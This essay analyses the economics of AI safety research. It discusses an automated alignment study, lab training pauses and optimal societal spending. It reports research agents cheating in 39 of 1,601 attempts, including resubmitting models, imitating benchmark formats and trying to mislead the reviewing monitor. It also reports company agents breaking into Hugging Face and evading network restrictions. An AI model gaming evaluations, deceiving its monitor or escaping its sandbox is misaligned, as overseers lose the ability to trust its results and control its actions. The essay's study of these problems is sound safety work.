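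A score's formula can determine whether the score rises with capability. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, while another is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is right more often.

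Developers with more capable models may also do more safety work, so a high correlation doesn't show that this work had no effect. Safety that comes from scale alone is also worth having. But estimating Jensen and colleagues' safety equation with such a benchmark could produce a negative τ. That would suggest that more powerful AI is automatically easier to make safe, even though the benchmark had mostly measured capability.

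Later work supports the view that some kinds of safety don't improve with scale. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench in 2025 to test whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Larger models did little better, and training models to reason made them worse at declining.

### An experiment that measures safety work directly

A cleaner way to measure safety work is to train one model with a new safety method and compare its results before and after. The model stays the same size, so scale can't explain the improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this with AI agents as the researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The report, which originally had the stronger title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August.

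They chose ten ways in which a deployed model might misbehave:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction that someone planted in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
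| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

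For each failure, four copies of Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They could not train on benchmark questions or on text from a larger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

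A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. A method that raises a model from 40 to 70 percent on a benchmark has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, which favours even progress. Closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 50 percent, while closing all of it on one and none on the other gives zero.

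Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. It usually helped in Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour in simulated conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so having several good tests for each failure was important.

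Accumulated knowledge also seemed to help. On sycophancy, agents closed 29 percent of the gap when they had the literature survey and 21 percent when they didn't. Stopping them from reading each other's results lowered the share closed from 23 to 17 percent. Each comparison rests on single runs, so these results only weakly support treating safety knowledge as a stock that makes later work more productive.

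### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

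The comparison is unfair to the humans because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also inflates the score. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

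One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the AI and human methods look larger than it is. On deception, it shows the AI methods closing 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closing 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed roughly 65 to 70 percent of the gap.

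The agents still cost much less than human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI use, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one person working eight hours costs $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the chips for training and of the people who built and checked the benchmarks.

Agents reached similar scores in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that didn't. This suggests that human guidance adds little once someone has turned the problem into a set of scores, although all the agents had read the same survey of human research.

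### Can a weaker model align a stronger one?

If developers use each generation of AI to align the next, the AI doing the research will often be weaker than the model it works on. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156) an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 158) to align. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent.

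The winning set contained about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that procedure has to prevent many more problems than these ten. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of Petri test that produced the final scores. A difference of two ECI points is small, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could align a successor far more capable than itself.

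### What AI labour can add to safety research

In this experiment, AI labour substituted well for human labour in inventing and testing methods, but it depended on benchmarks that people had built. Where nobody can write a reliable test, adding agents may produce more results without improving safety.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research is of this kind. They worry less about agents sabotaging the work than about errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers sure they have succeeded when they have failed. In Gan's model, hazard falls as e^(−S). If researchers believe S is 3 but a third of their results are wrong and S is really 2, the hazard is 2.7 times what they think.

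Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some imitated the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded, and the monitor could have missed some cases.

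Slow tests could be a further limit. The five agents could try 150 methods in 48 hours because each training run took half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each test took two days, the agents could complete only five in the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that automated alignment research could improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

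### The cost of safety training to performance

Safety training can make a model less useful, for example by teaching it to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The agents found methods that met this standard for all ten failures, so large losses on these tests aren't inevitable.

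The check was not sensitive enough to show that the methods left the model's abilities intact. A method failed only if the range of uncertainty around its score lay entirely below the original model's range. On a test with 500 questions where the original model scored 60 percent, a method could lower the score by 8 points and still pass. A method could also have damaged abilities that nobody tested.

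On three of the seven failures, none of the human ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which gives a sense of how easily safety training can go wrong. The agents had the advantage of seeing which methods failed and trying something else.

Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning problems. The size of the decline depends on the training method, so one experiment can't establish a general rate at which developers trade performance for safety.

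These results also don't give a value for τ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. The methods of Chen and colleagues worked on somewhat larger models, which is mildly encouraging. But those models were far weaker than the leading ones and probably couldn't cause a catastrophe however they were trained.

### Delayed training and a shelved model

Safety concerns led companies to pause the training or release of models several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. Later that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU,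 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

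Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training from November to January and is reassigning more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. This would nearly double its safety staff, which Glass.ai counts at 119, although much of the new work is on security. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

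The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a six-week delay would lose about 1.6 points if everything later slips by the same amount. The loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms and existing models during the delay. The safety benefit is much harder to estimate. At the rate of safety learning Gan assumes, six more weeks would cut later hazard by about 11 percent, but no measurement supports that rate.

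These decisions show that safety work sometimes does more than compete for chips. When a model behaves badly enough, its developer can't use the capability it has already paid for, and more safety work may be the fastest way to turn that capability into a product. But a delay shows only what a company was willing to give up, and the public can't yet see how much safer the delayed models will be.

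### How much should society spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. It starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spending that amount over two decades would take roughly 5 percent of GDP each year.

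He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

The 5 percent is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely. Jones therefore builds a model in which people give up some consumption now for a better chance of surviving to consume later. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his cases, even if future generations are given no weight. The best amount varies widely with the assumptions. It is 5.9 percent of GDP in a case where spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent in one where future generations are given weight.

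One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. If Anthropic had put 6 percent of the $4.1 billion it reportedly spent on training models in 2025 into safety, that would have been about $250 million, less than a thousandth as much.

A simpler calculation than Jones's shows why effectiveness matters so much. Suppose that removing all the risk is worth B percent of GDP a year, and that each h percent of GDP spent halves the risk that remains. Society should keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which gives

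best spending = h × log₂(0.69 × B / h),

or nothing if the formula gives a negative number. With Jones's value of life, B is 5 for a 1 percent risk over two decades and 50 for a 10 percent risk:

| Spending that halves the risk (h) | Best spending for a 1 percent risk | Best spending for a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 4% | Nothing | 12.5% |

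The calculation ignores that each further sacrifice is harder for people as they get poorer, so the largest figures are probably too high. For a 1 percent risk, the best amount to spend is small if safety work is very effective, because a little is enough, and zero if it is very ineffective, because the money would be wasted. For a 10 percent risk, spending is worthwhile even at the lowest effectiveness in the table.

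Nobody has measured h. Chen and colleagues come closest to putting a price on safety work, with agents that improved a small model's benchmark scores for a few hundred dollars. To calculate h from this result, researchers would also need to know how much a higher score lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
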